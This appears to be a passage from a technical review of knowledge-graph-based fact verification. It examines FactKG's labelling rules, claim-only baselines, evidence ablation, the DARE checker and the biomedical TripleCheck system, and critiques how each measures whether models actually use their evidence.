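*Task Matters* (2025) is less optimistic. It also finds that GPT-4o tends to rely on its own knowledge when acting as a judge. It warns that stronger models may be worse, because GPT-5.2 showed the steepest decline in one of its tests where evidence conflicted with memory. GPT-5's results as a judge count against that prediction, at least for grading short answers. Lee and colleagues do not claim that their findings extend to fact verification.

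Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested fact verification in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They first asked seven models for verdicts without evidence, then gave them evidence that conflicted with those verdicts. When a model was confidently wrong, accurate evidence corrected it in only 25% to 44% of cases. When models were confidently right and the evidence was altered to mislead them, DeepSeek-v3 kept its verdict 72% of the time and Llama3-8B 30%.

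Sun and colleagues count it as a success when a correct verdict survives misleading evidence, because they aim to find the truth. In a test of attribution, it would be a failure. For example, CAQA requires a checker to accept for the moment that Portuguese is an official language of Afghanistan. CAQA's scores can't separate errors caused by memory from those caused by keywords, but running the checker on the claims without evidence would help show how much it relies on memory.

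## FactKG: does the checker use the evidence?

Running a checker with and without its triples helps show whether it relies on them or on memory. Several researchers have done this on FactKG, a dataset of 108,675 claims about facts in DBpedia.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *FactKG*, built the claims from an existing collection of sentences that express DBpedia triples. The claims need five types of reasoning. The paper's examples are about a cruise ship:

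| Type | Claim | Triples that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| One-hop | AIDAstella was built by Meyer Werft. | The ship's builder |
| Conjunction | AIDA Cruise line operated the AIDAstella which was built by Meyer Werft. | The ship's operator and its builder |
| Existence | Meyer Werft had a parent company. | Any parent company of Meyer Werft |
| Multi-hop | AIDAstella was built by a company in Papenburg. | A chain from the ship through its unnamed builder to Papenburg |
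| Negation | AIDAstella was not built by Meyer Werft in Papenburg. | The builder and its location, which make the claim false |

Many claims have a conversational style, and some are questions that take a fact for granted, such as "When was Messi in Barcelona?"

Kim and colleagues made false claims mostly by replacing an entity with another of the same type, for example Meyer Werft with Samsung. The new entity had to be more than four hops from every entity in the claim, and an entailment model had to classify the old and new sentences as contradictory. Two graduate students reviewed 1,000 altered claims and agreed that 99.4% of them were false.

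The distance rule helps avoid claims that are true by accident, but it also excludes some of the most plausible errors. In a graph that records the country of each city, Kraków is only two hops from Warsaw, so the method would never change Marie Curie's birthplace from Warsaw to Kraków.

### Two labels for three situations

FactKG labels every claim "supported" or "refuted". "Refuted" covers both contradicted and unsupported claims, so a missing fact counts as a false one. Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026), in *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, give the example of a claim that the artist Keith Haring had a predecessor. DBpedia has no predecessor triple for Haring, so the expected answer is "refuted". The same template produces claims that someone had a spouse, a child or a religion. If DBpedia doesn't list a person's spouse, a true claim that the person had one would be labelled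 "refuted".

When a claim is negated, the same missing triple counts as support, as it does under ClaimPKG's instructions. One of FactKG's templates produces "Apple did not have a parent company", and the only evidence for such a claim is the absence of a triple.

Some labels for negated claims are odd even if the graph is complete. Meyer Werft built the AIDAstella, so most readers would accept the claim "AIDAstella was not built by Samsung in Papenburg". Kim and colleagues label it "refuted" because they treat it as two statements, that Samsung did not build the ship and that Samsung is in Papenburg, and the second is false.

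The FactKG paper also gives two different rules for negated multi-hop claims. In the main text, a claim that the builder is not in Papenburg is supported if the builder has some other location. If DBpedia listed both Papenburg and Germany as locations for the builder, Meyer Werft, the claim would be supported even though it is false. In the appendix, the claim is supported if no triple places the builder in the named city, so a triple missing from DBpedia would be enough to make the claim supported.

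A score on FactKG therefore doesn't measure whether a checker can recognise that the evidence is insufficient. This is difficult for language models. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on claims about 80 databases. More than half scored below 55% accuracy, and both open and commercial models had difficulty abstaining when there was no evidence to decide a claim.

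### Graph networks and plain text

Upadhyay and colleagues compared several kinds of checker on FactKG's 9,041 test claims. Each checker received the one-hop subgraph, which contains every triple that includes an entity named in the claim. This is enough for the Papenburg example, because the builder appears in triples with both the ship and Papenburg. For longer chains, the subgraph can lack a middle link.

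The simplest checker used 29 hand-made features, such as the number of triples and the share of the claim's entities that appear in them. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, reached 66.54% accuracy with these features. The most useful feature was the number of disconnected pieces in the subgraph, and false claims tended to have more pieces. This is probably because of the distance rule. If a substituted entity is more than four hops away, the triples around it can't connect to the rest of a one-hop subgraph. The feature may work less well on ordinary errors, where the wrong entity is often closely related to the right one.

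A graph neural network represents each entity as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it using the numbers of neighbouring entities. Upadhyay and colleagues tested QA-GNN, which combines such a network with a language model that reads the claim, and a variant of it. They also tested BERT, a small language model from 2018, by writing the triples out as text after the claim. Opsahl (2024), in *Fact or Fiction?*, had earlier tested both approaches with the same retrieval method. The figures are accuracy in percent:

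| Checker | All claims | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost with 29 features | 66.54 | 41.10 |
| QA-GNN | 69.64 | 50.61 |
| QA-GNN variant | 69.74 | 48.40 |
| BERT | 92.68 | 91.70 |
| QA-GNN (Opsahl) | 78.08 | 79.60 |
| BERT (Opsahl) | 93.49 | 92.54 |

Upadhyay and colleagues suggest two reasons their graph networks did badly on negation. The networks pass information only along triples that exist, so they have difficulty representing a missing triple. They also combine the graph's entities into one summary before the final decision, whereas BERT can compare each word of the claim with each word of the triples.

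Neither explanation was tested. Opsahl's results are evidence against the idea that graph networks can't handle missing triples, because the same type of network scored 79.60% on negation, slightly above its own average. A difference in training or implementation may explain much of the 29-point gap between the two papers. The loss of word-by-word comparison is a more plausible explanation, since Opsahl's network also did much worse than BERT on claims without negation.

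### High accuracy with low precision

On the 856 test claims tagged as substitutions, Upadhyay and colleagues' BERT was 93.08% accurate, but the precision of its "supported" verdicts was only 34.5%. Both figures can be right because very few of these claims are supported. The paper doesn't give the counts, but the published accuracy, precision and recall imply roughly these:

| | BERT: supported | BERT: refuted | Total |
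|---|---|---|---|
| **Label: supported** | 27 | 8 | 35 |
| **Label: refuted** | 51 | 770 | 821 |
| **Total** | 78 | 778 | 856 |

BERT is right on 797 of 856 claims (93.1%). But only 27 of the 78 claims it marks as supported have that label, so about two in three of those verdicts are wrong.

A program that always answered "refuted" would be about 96% accurate on these claims, better than BERT. The precision of "supported" is low here but 93.6% on the whole test set, where the two labels are almost equally common. Low precision would matter in a setting where most claims are false.

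### What a model scores from the claim alone

Upadhyay and colleagues also tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 300 of the test claims. In one condition, the model was given only the claim and had to answer from memory. In the other, it was also given the one-hop subgraph and ten worked examples, and was told to use only the triples and cite them.

| Model | Claim only | Claim and triples | Gain (95% interval) |
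|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.67% | 84.33% | 12.67 points (6.7 to 18.7) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.67% | 84.00% | 9.33 points (4.0 to 14.7) |

Without the claim-only scores, a reader might take 84% as a measure of how well the models check claims against a graph. But they could already get more than 70% right without a graph. For GPT-4.1-mini, the paper reports how the two conditions overlap:

| | Right with triples | Wrong with triples |
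|---|---|---|
| **Right from the claim alone** | 203 | 21 |
| **Wrong from the claim alone** | 49 | 27 |

GPT-4.1-mini gave 252 correct verdicts with the triples, and it gave 203 of those without them too. It may have used the triples in those 203 cases, but its accuracy can't show that it did. The 76 claims it got wrong from memory are more informative. With the triples, it got 49 of them (64%) right. The triples also led to errors on 21 claims it had got right from memory.

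A checker's score should be compared with a claim-only score, because test sets contain different shares of well-known facts. A checker that scores 84% where memory alone gives 80% has gained little from its evidence, while one that scores 75% on obscure facts, where memory gives 50%, has gained much more. The claim-only score should come from the same model on the same claims, since a stronger model usually gets more claims right from memory.

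Accuracy without the graph can reflect more than memory, however. Kim and colleagues trained two versions of BERT on FactKG's claims without any triples. The ordinary version, whose pretraining included Wikipedia, scored 65.20%. BlueBERT, pretrained on biomedical text instead, scored 59.93%, while always giving the more common label would score 51.35%. BlueBERT's advantage over that baseline probably comes mostly from patterns in the wording of the claims. The ordinary version's lead of about five points over BlueBERT may come from facts it learned from Wikipedia. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026), which studies question answering, likewise cautions that accuracy without a graph can't confirm or rule out memorisation.

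The gain from adding triples is also an imperfect measure of evidence use. The triples gave GPT-4.1-mini a net gain of 28 correct verdicts, 16 of them on existence claims, which make up less than a quarter of the sample. Some of these gains come from facts the model lacked, such as Mo Courtney's religion. Others may come from learning FactKG's conventions. For example, when answering from memory, the model took "predecessor" in the claim about Keith Haring to mean an artistic influence, while FactKG expects "refuted" because there is no such triple. From memory, the model also refused to answer some claims written as questions, such as one about the name of Pat Screen's spouse.

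On multi-hop claims, GPT-4.1-mini scored 73.03% in both conditions. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that the subgraph may lack the middle links or that the model may fail to connect the links it has. Their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

With triples, GPT-4.1-mini was right on 93.79% of refuted claims but only 69.92% of supported ones, calling 37 of the 123 supported claims "refuted". Upadhyay and colleagues attribute the gap to absence being easier to detect than presence. The lack of a third verdict may also contribute, because a model that can't find the deciding triple can't answer "unsupported".

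### Whether the cited triples support the verdict

When given evidence, GPT-4.1-mini cited triples in all 300 answers, with an average of 6.28 citations from subgraphs that averaged 36.7 triples. Upadhyay and colleagues say in their error analysis that this confirms "genuine evidence engagement". But in their limitations section they acknowledge that the presence of citations doesn't establish that they are faithful, and they leave it to future work to check whether the cited triples entail or contradict the claims.

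The model's citations do not show that it used the evidence, because its instructions required citations and it would be expected to provide them even if it had decided from memory. One answer cited 59 triples, which gives a reader little help in finding the decisive one. In Dey and Collomosse's test, accurate verdicts often came with citations that did not entail the claim.

### Selecting ten triples

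BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and about half of the FactKG inputs are longer than that. The one-hop subgraph has more than 50 triples on average, at about 13 tokens each. Anything past the limit is cut off, even if it includes the triple needed to check the claim.

Upadhyay and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1-mini help select ten triples per claim. A program first reduces the subgraph to at most 24 triples. It keeps those that mention an entity from the claim or have a relation that is often useful, such as birth date or spouse, and ranks the rest by how many words they share with the claim. GPT-4.1-mini then scores each triple for relevance from 0 to 1. The final ranking weights the model's ranking at 0.7 and word overlap at 0.3.

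They trained BERT on the same 9,645 claims with different selections of triples, and tested it on the original test set:

| Triples in the training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All, cut off at 512 tokens | 52.70% |
| Ten chosen at random | 73.48% |
| Ten chosen by rules and word overlap | 77.54% |
| Ten chosen with GPT-4.1-mini | 78.85% |

Ten random triples account for 20.8 points of the 26.2-point rise from 52.70% to 78.85%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on selecting relevant triples. The rules and word overlap add 4.1 points, and GPT-4.1-mini adds only 1.3.

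Cut-off inputs can't fully explain the score of 52.70% either, because BERT reached 92.68% with the same limit of 512 tokens when Upadhyay and colleagues trained it on all 86,367 training claims. With only 9,645 claims, it may have failed to learn the task from long inputs and answered "refuted" almost every time. That would fit its overall accuracy, which was just above the 51.35% from always giving the more common label, and its score of 95.03% on substitutions, where always answering "refuted" gives about 96%. Upadhyay and colleagues instead suggest that it scored high on substitutions because the triples these claims need come early enough to survive the cut.

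Selection seems to have helped BERT more during training than during testing. When the test inputs also contained only selected triples, the model trained on selected triples had an accuracy of 76.00%, slightly lower than with the original inputs. The paper doesn't report a claim-only BERT trained on the same 9,645 claims, so it's unclear how much of the 78.85% depends on the triples. Opsahl's claim-only BERT, trained on the full data, scored 68.99%.

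### DARE: arguing for and against a claim

A newer checker has a language model select triples and look for more when the case is unclear. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, a different team from the one behind BioKaLMA, use Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in three roles:

1. The retriever fetches all triples around the entities in the claim and keeps the most relevant ones.
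2. The reasoner gives one score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the evidence supports the claim, and another for how strongly it refutes it.
3. The controller compares the two scores. If they differ by at least 0.5, it gives a verdict. Otherwise, it adds the entities in the selected triples to the search and starts another round, up to a maximum of five.

The paper's example is a claim that Aaron Boogaard was from Canada, where French is one of the languages. The first round finds his birthplace but nothing about languages, so the scores are 0.55 for the claim and 0.45 against. The second round searches the graph around Canada and finds French, and the scores become 0.95 for and 0.10 against.

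The paper gives the final gap as 0.85, but under its formula the gap is 0.50, just enough to stop. The formula keeps each side's highest score from any round, so the score against is still 0.45. If the first score against had been 0.50, the checker would have continued searching even after finding both facts, because the score against can never fall.

These are the accuracies on FactKG, in percent. PGR is an earlier system in which GPT-4o writes small programs to search the graph, and the BERT column is from Opsahl:

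| Type | PGR | DARE | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 93.30 | 94.44 | 97.40 |
| Conjunction | 89.95 | 87.58 | 97.51 |
| Existence | 93.10 | 95.23 | 97.31 |
| Multi-hop | 75.96 | 77.28 | 80.32 |
| Negation | 81.16 | 88.89 | 92.54 |
| All | 86.82 | 88.12 | 93.49 |

Li and colleagues call DARE's result state of the art, but their comparison omits BERT with triples, which did better on every type of claim. DARE has the advantage of needing no training on FactKG. BERT was trained on tens of thousands of FactKG claims, so it learned their patterns and labelling rules and might do much worse on other data.

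DARE's accuracy fell to 63.20% when the reasoner considered only one side, because the model then answered "supported" too often. It fell to 70.11% with a single round and to 72.21% without the step that selects relevant triples. The paper describes separate prompts for the two sides, but the published prompt has the model give both scores and a verdict in one answer. The gain may therefore come from asking for a score against the claim rather than from a debate between independent arguments.

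The same prompt makes DARE's verdicts hard to interpret as attribution, because it instructs the model to use its own knowledge along with the triples, and to rely on that knowledge if the triples are irrelevant. DARE can therefore label a claim "supported" when no triple supports it. Li and colleagues don't report Qwen3-8B's score from the claims alone, so we don't know how much the graph contributes to the 88.12%.

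The prompt also tells the model to be very confident that a claim is false if the claim and the evidence name different objects. This rule works only for relations that can have only one object, and a country can have several languages.

The paper reports claim-only scores for some models on a second dataset, Fact-FOLX-KG, whose claims involve more complex logic, such as counting and comparison. GPT-4o scored 62.47% from the claims alone. Two systems that gave GPT-4o access to the graph scored 53.61% and 44.84%, so using a graph doesn't guarantee an improvement over memory. DARE scored 79.26%, but again there is no claim-only score for Qwen3-8B.

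### Removing or altering the evidence

A more direct test is to change the triples and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose the claim is that Meyer Werft built the AIDAstella:

| Evidence | Checker that follows the triples | Checker that relies on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original triples | Supported | Supported |
| Builder triple removed | Unsupported | Supported |
| Builder changed to Samsung | Contradicted | Supported |

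None of these FactKG experiments deliberately removes or alters the deciding triple, but one of Opsahl's comparisons has a similar effect. BERT's accuracy on existence claims was 97.31% when it received the whole one-hop subgraph, but 59.05% when it received only triples connecting two entities named in the claim. Existence claims usually name only one entity, so this restriction usually left them without evidence. BERT therefore depended on the triples for these claims, although Opsahl trained a separate model for each condition.

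The closest direct test uses sentences instead of triples. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, asked a checker for a verdict and the sentences behind it, removed those sentences, and asked again. They repeated this four times. A checker that follows the evidence should switch to "not enough information", which corresponds to "unsupported", and lose all of its original accuracy. These are the results on FEVER, in percent:

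| Checker | Original accuracy | Share lost after one removal | Share lost after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.24 | 54.91 | 78.21 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.78 | 75.15 | 98.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.08 | 43.79 | 67.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.18 | 10.75 | 11.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, also trained on removed evidence | 95.66 | 99.06 | 99.99 |

Llama with ordinary fine-tuning was the most accurate checker but the least sensitive to its evidence. It kept its correct verdict on about 86% of claims after the sentences it had cited were removed.

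There are other possible reasons besides memory. A document may contain other sentences that support the same claim, so removing one sentence is weak evidence. Deng and colleagues also left claims labelled "not enough information" out of their data, so ordinary fine-tuning gave the model no examples of that answer. The model may have learned to always choose between the other two answers, as a checker trained on FactKG must.

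The proposed solution is to train on each claim twice, once with the full evidence and the correct verdict, and once without the relevant sentences and with "not enough information" as the answer. On three other datasets, the resulting checker lost 92% to 96% of its accuracy after one removal, so its reliance on the evidence carried over to new subjects. However, this training can lower accuracy when nothing is removed. On Climate-FEVER, a set of climate claims, that accuracy was 74.86%, compared with 84.45% after ordinary fine-tuning.

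Experiments with altered graphs also provide some evidence. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, found that they could greatly change a graph's meaning and structure without reducing the performance of models that used it for question answering and recommendation. Those models are old, but *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports a newer experiment in which language models answered two-step questions after one triple in a small graph was changed. The models often ignored the change and answered from memory.

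On FactKG, replacing triples would be more informative than removing them. Removing the triple that supports a claim should change the verdict from "supported" to "refuted", but a claim that is already "refuted" should keep its label whether or not the checker uses the triples. Replacing a triple can test both kinds of claim. If the graph listed Samsung as the builder of the AIDAstella, a checker that follows the triples would accept the false claim about Samsung and reject the true one about Meyer Werft.

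## TripleCheck: biomedical answers and an incomplete graph

FactKG treats a fact missing from DBpedia as false. That rule would be dangerous in medicine, where no graph covers every drug and disease and new findings appear all the time. *TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025) describes a checker for answers from retrieval-augmented systems, in which a language model writes from passages that a search has found. The checker compares each claim in an answer with those passages and with a biomedical knowledge graph. It leaves the answer unchanged and shows readers the evidence for and against each part.

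All three researchers work at the drug company Novo Nordisk. The graph is proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the tests exactly, though González and colleagues suggest using public graphs such as PrimeKG to build similar systems.

### Following one claim through both checks

One of the paper's example sentences states that vitamin B12 deficiency raises blood levels of the amino acid homocysteine, and that homocysteine is a risk factor for heart disease.

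TripleCheck extracts triples from the answer with GPT-4.1 and with a separate program that finds the names of genes, chemicals and diseases and the relations between them. It merges the results, spells out abbreviations and links the names to the graph. A language model then screens the triples for consistency with the answer. The example triples are (vitamin B12 deficiency, increases, homocysteine levels) and (homocysteine, is a risk factor for, heart disease).

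For the first check, TripleCheck also extracts triples from the retrieved passages. If an extracted triple is identical to the claim's triple, the passages support the claim. Otherwise, a language model reads the passages and decides whether they entail the claim, contradict it or do neither.

For the second check, TripleCheck searches the graph for the triple or a close variant. If it finds none, it fetches documents that mention both entities and uses the same prompt to have the language model judge them. An opposing triple, such as "B12 deficiency lowers homocysteine", counts as a contradiction.

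The two checks together put each claim into one of four categories:

| | Graph supports the claim | Graph does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Passages support the claim** | Fully Supported | Supported by Context Only |
| **Passages do not** | Supported by KG Only | Unsupported |

One extra flag marks claims that a passage contradicts, and another marks claims that the graph contradicts. A claim can be both supported and flagged, which is useful in a field where studies often disagree.

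The first half of the B12 sentence is also a claim in SciFact, a test set of scientific claims that people checked against paper abstracts. SciFact labels it unsupported by the evidence provided. TripleCheck also found no support in the passages but found some through the graph, so the claim is "Supported by KG Only". The two results are compatible because attribution depends on the source. In such cases, González and colleagues recommend looking for a better citation instead of treating the claim as false.

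### What "supported by the graph" can rest on

A claim can count as supported by the graph even if no triple matches it, because the document search may have supplied the evidence. González and colleagues describe the B12 claim as well supported in the graph but don't say whether the support came from a triple or a document.

The prompt for judging documents is also lenient. It tells the model to accept a statement that is "biologically plausible" and consistent with accepted background knowledge, and to favour a positive answer. A textbook fact could therefore pass with almost any document. The B12 claim failed the passage check, so the model isn't always this lenient, but a reader can't tell from the category when it has been. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) uses a much stricter prompt for biomedical claims. The model may not use its own knowledge and must answer "unverifiable" if the evidence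 doesn't address the claim.

Matching triples can be wrong too, because software extracted them from papers, patents and trial records. TripleCheck records the source documents, so a reader can look them up. An audit in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) suggests that this is worth doing. It examined a different system, which answers questions about rare diseases from a graph and cites papers. GPT-4.1 compared 200 of the system's claims with the abstracts cited for them. The abstracts entailed 53% of the claims and contradicted 1%. For the other 46%, the abstract was on the right topic but did not state the claim. The full papers may support some of these claims.

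González and colleagues interpret "Fully Supported" as a sign of robust scientific consensus. This goes too far, because a single study could provide the support in both checks. The graph draws on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and the retrieved passages may come from the same papers.

### What the triples leave out

The paper's own examples of extraction show how much of a claim's meaning can disappear before either check begins:

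| Claim | Extracted triples | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Albendazole is used to treat lymphatic filariasis. | (Albendazole, treats, lymphatic filariasis) | Very little |
| DMRT1 is a sex-determining gene that the MHM region regulates epigenetically. | (DMRT1, associated with, sex determination) and (MHM region, regulates, DMRT1) | That the gene determines sex, and how the region regulates it |
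| In response to SRC activation, leukemia-associated Rho guanine nucleotide-exchange factor represses RhoA. | (Rho guanine nucleotide exchange factor, inhibits, RhoA) and (SRC activation, induces, Rho guanine nucleotide exchange factor) | The condition, and which exchange factor it is |

The last claim is that an exchange factor inhibits another protein, RhoA, when a third, SRC, is active. The first triple states that the inhibition happens in general. The second connects SRC to the factor but not to the inhibition, so the two together don't restore the original claim. Evidence that SRC induces the factor in one experiment and that the factor inhibits RhoA in another would support both triples, even if SRC had nothing to do with the inhibition.

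The extraction also drops "leukemia-associated", so a claim about one protein becomes a claim about its whole family. Proteins in this family normally activate RhoA, so a graph may well contain a triple that contradicts the broader claim. That triple would not necessarily refute the original claim, which is about one member of the family under one condition.

Much of this loss is deliberate. The extraction prompt limits entities to four words and bans qualifiers and experimental treatments, so that the names match entries in the graph. It instructs the model to use "Directed Link" when the direction of a relation is in doubt. That label also covers correlations and associations, so a causal claim can become a claim about an association, which is easier to support.

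Another instruction is to leave effects such as "loss" or "increase" out of entity names. The example keeps "Vitamin B12 deficiency", probably because it is an established medical term. But if an answer says that losing a certain gene increases inflammation, the model has to drop "losing" and reverse the relation, giving a triple in which the gene decreases inflammation. If it drops "losing" without reversing the relation, the triple will mean the opposite of the answer.

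Doses, dates and patient groups cause the same problem. In each of these invented pairs, the first statement is true and the second is false, but both could produce the same triple:

| | True | False | Triple for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | An adult can take 1 g of paracetamol for a headache. | An adult can take 20 g of paracetamol for a headache. | (paracetamol, treats, headache) |
| Date | In 2003, doctors prescribed rofecoxib for arthritis. | In 2010, doctors prescribed rofecoxib for arthritis. | (rofecoxib, treats, arthritis) |
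| Patients | Aspirin is a suitable treatment for fever in most adults. | Aspirin is a suitable treatment for fever in young children. | (aspirin, treats, fever) |

Twenty grams of paracetamol can cause fatal liver damage, rofecoxib's maker withdrew it in 2004, and aspirin given to children with viral infections can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness. A checker that uses only the triples would mark the dangerous statements as supported.

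Missing conditions can also make true statements appear to contradict each other. Exercise raises the heart rate during a run but lowers the resting heart rate over months of training. Without the timing, these facts become the triples "exercise increases heart rate" and "exercise decreases heart rate", a pattern that TripleCheck flags as a contradiction.

The step that screens triples against the answer is unlikely to catch such omissions, because it checks whether the answer supports the triple, and a triple that leaves out a detail usually passes. A better check would also test whether the triples together express everything in the original sentence.

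One remedy is to attach qualifiers to triples, as Liu and colleagues do in *TriQua*. For medical research, *A phenotype-driven and evidence-governed framework for knowledge graph enrichment and hypotheses discovery* (2026) similarly stores each claim with a fourth field for the type of evidence and the context, and ranks claims partly by how well the population studied matches the one of interest. But keeping the dose in the claim helps only if the graph also records doses. According to *Medaka* (2025), existing biomedical graphs often focus narrowly on molecular interactions or adverse events and overlook drug leaflet content such as dosage guidelines, warnings and contraindications. *Medaka* builds a graph from the leaflets.

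### A SciFact score that mostly ignores the graph

González and colleagues tested TripleCheck on SciFact's development set. These are its results beside four smaller models that, like TripleCheck, had no training on SciFact:

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT, trained on general and medical entailment | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| DeBERTa, trained on general and medical entailment | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
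| TripleCheck | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| PubMedBERT, trained on general entailment only | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| DeBERTa, trained on general entailment only | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

TripleCheck ranks third of five on SciFact. González and colleagues call this competitive, which is fair for a system they did not tune for SciFact, but both models with medical entailment training scored higher than TripleCheck without using a knowledge graph. The paper also lists a score of 0.72 for MultiVerS, a system trained for this kind of task, but that score is from the test set, which contains different claims.

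The score is weak evidence of how well the graph check works because of how González and colleagues convert TripleCheck's output into SciFact's labels. They label a claim "supported" only if the retrieved passages support all its triples and nothing contradicts any of them. They label it "refuted" if any triple is contradicted, and "not enough info" otherwise. Support from the graph alone therefore can't make a claim count as supported. The graph could affect the score only through contradictions, and the paper gives no score for TripleCheck without the graph.

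For example, on the B12 claim, TripleCheck's "Supported by KG Only" becomes "not enough info", which matches SciFact's label. A checker with no graph would find nothing and also match the label.

The graph's benefit appears in a separate analysis. About 10% of the claims that SciFact labels unsupported or contradicted fell into "Supported by KG Only". González and colleagues inspected these and concluded that they were factual but lacked support in the passages provided. This conclusion is plausible and useful for unsupported claims like the one about B12, but harder to accept for contradicted claims, which conflict with an abstract. Support from the graph might then reflect a real scientific dispute, a condition lost in extraction, or an error. The paper doesn't separate the two groups or report how many claims the researchers inspected.

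### One expert's view

González and colleagues also showed 30 SciFact claims, with their passages and TripleCheck's evidence, to one biomedical researcher, who filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview. The researcher found that splitting answers into triples made it easier to accept the well-supported parts and look harder at the rest. Some explanations were as hard to follow as the original papers, and the researcher wanted key terms highlighted and a choice of how much detail to see. The researcher also noticed that the abstracts did not back some of the claims that SciFact labels as supported.

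When only the graph supported a claim, the researcher took this as a gap in the retrieved passages, not a problem with the claim. The researcher also tended to trust the graph more than other evidence. That trust may be too high, since automatic extraction produced the graph and the support may come from the document search. González and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations increased people's trust even when a system was wrong.

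The researcher saw static pages instead of a working system, and nobody measured whether the evidence led to more accurate judgements. One person's opinion can suggest improvements to TripleCheck, but it can't show that the tool helps people make better decisions. González and colleagues plan to compare people with and without TripleCheck on accuracy, speed and confidence.

### When a gap makes a true claim look false

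González and colleagues acknowledge that their graph may lack recent findings and rare conditions, so true claims can be labeled unsupported. They treat an unsupported claim as one that may be new science, an unfounded assertion or something missing from the graph. They don't report how many of the claims TripleCheck labels unsupported are true.

An experiment in *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) measures what missing triples can do to a checker. A language model answered 720 questions about whether an item belongs to a set, such as the side effects of a drug, with triples from PrimeKG as evidence:

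| Evidence | Recall on true claims | Recall on false claims | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 12 triples | 48.3% | 95.3% | 71.8% |
| Complete lists | 91.1% | 91.4% | 91.3% |

With the short lists, the model rejected more than half of the true claims. The median drug in PrimeKG has 43 side effects and the longest list has 338, so stopping at 12 left out the relevant side effect for 78% of the true claims about side effects. On these questions, the model's balanced accuracy was 64.2% with the short list and 72.5% with no list. Warning the model that the evidence might be incomplete helped with one of the three types of question and made no difference to the other two.

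Retrieval caused these omissions, and complete lists fixed them. A checker would have the same difficulty with a fact missing from the graph itself, but fetching more triples would not help.

The same paper includes a version of the replacement test, which the FactKG experiments lacked. On questions about contraindications, the model scored 53.7% from the question alone and 95.8% with the complete triples. With triples from a different question, it scored 52.5%, so it was relying on the evidence. This makes complete evidence more important, because a model that relies closely on its triples can answer wrongly when a relevant one is missing.

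The evidence from comparing whole graphs is less clear. In *MedRAGChecker*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) combine a score from retrieved text with a score from a graph. They use two graphs: DRKG, which covers 62.7% of the entity pairs in the claims, and BioPortal, which covers 94.2%. They report that adding DRKG raised the share of claims marked contradicted from 29.2% to 34.2%, while adding BioPortal lowered it to 25.2%. They attribute the difference to coverage.

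Their detailed results don't match these averages. The table shows the share of claims marked contradicted, in percent, in answers from three medical models, with averages calculated from the rows:

| Model that wrote the answers | Text only | With DRKG | With BioPortal, same rule | With BioPortal, restricted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 20.7 | 10.4 | 20.8 | 9.1 |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 24.3 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 22.4 |
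| Meditron3-8B | 14.6 | 27.3 | 15.7 | 13.5 |
| Average | 19.9 | 21.1 | 20.4 | 15.0 |

DRKG nearly doubled the share for one model and halved it for another. When both graphs used the same rule for combining scores, their averages were almost equal. Most of BioPortal's advantage came from a restricted rule, under which the graph can change a verdict only when the text score is above 0.7 and the graph score is below 0.3. Ji and colleagues did not test DRKG with this rule because DRKG's scores are mostly below 0.3 already.

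The restricted rule also doesn't solve the problem of gaps in the graph. In the main formula, BioPortal's score is the highest of three signs that two entities are connected. A low score therefore means the checker found little connection, possibly because a triple is missing. In one example, the rule correctly rejects the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. It could reject a true claim in the same way if BioPortal had entries for both entities but no link between them.

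Ji and colleagues report that, on claims where adding the graph switched the verdict between entailed and not entailed, people agreed with the combined verdict 69.8% of the time and with the text-only verdict 63.4% of the time. Because the two verdicts on each of these claims are opposites, the rates can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one of the figures must measure something else.

When no triple matches, TripleCheck searches documents, but this fills only some of the gaps. *CLADE* (2026) compared 1,800 PrimeKG facts about drugs and diseases with the drugs' Wikipedia articles. For at least 66.4% of the facts, the article did not name the disease. For 13.3%, the text named only the disease's broader family. TripleCheck searches a much larger collection, but it requires a document to mention both entities, so it would exclude a text that names only the broader family.

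Some measures define missing evidence as an error. *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (2026) counts a claim as unsupported if its triple is absent from the retrieved subgraph. That label is accurate as long as the resulting rate isn't taken for a rate of false claims. *Med-V1* (2026), which compares claims with cited papers, goes further and counts claims as "content hallucinations" whether the evidence is neutral or contradicts them.

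In *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) check claims against UMLS, a medical graph with more than 23 million relations. If their checker, FAITH, can't match an entity to the graph, it instead labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score. This prevents true claims about new drugs from lowering the score, but it does the same for claims about drugs that don't exist, since they have no match either.

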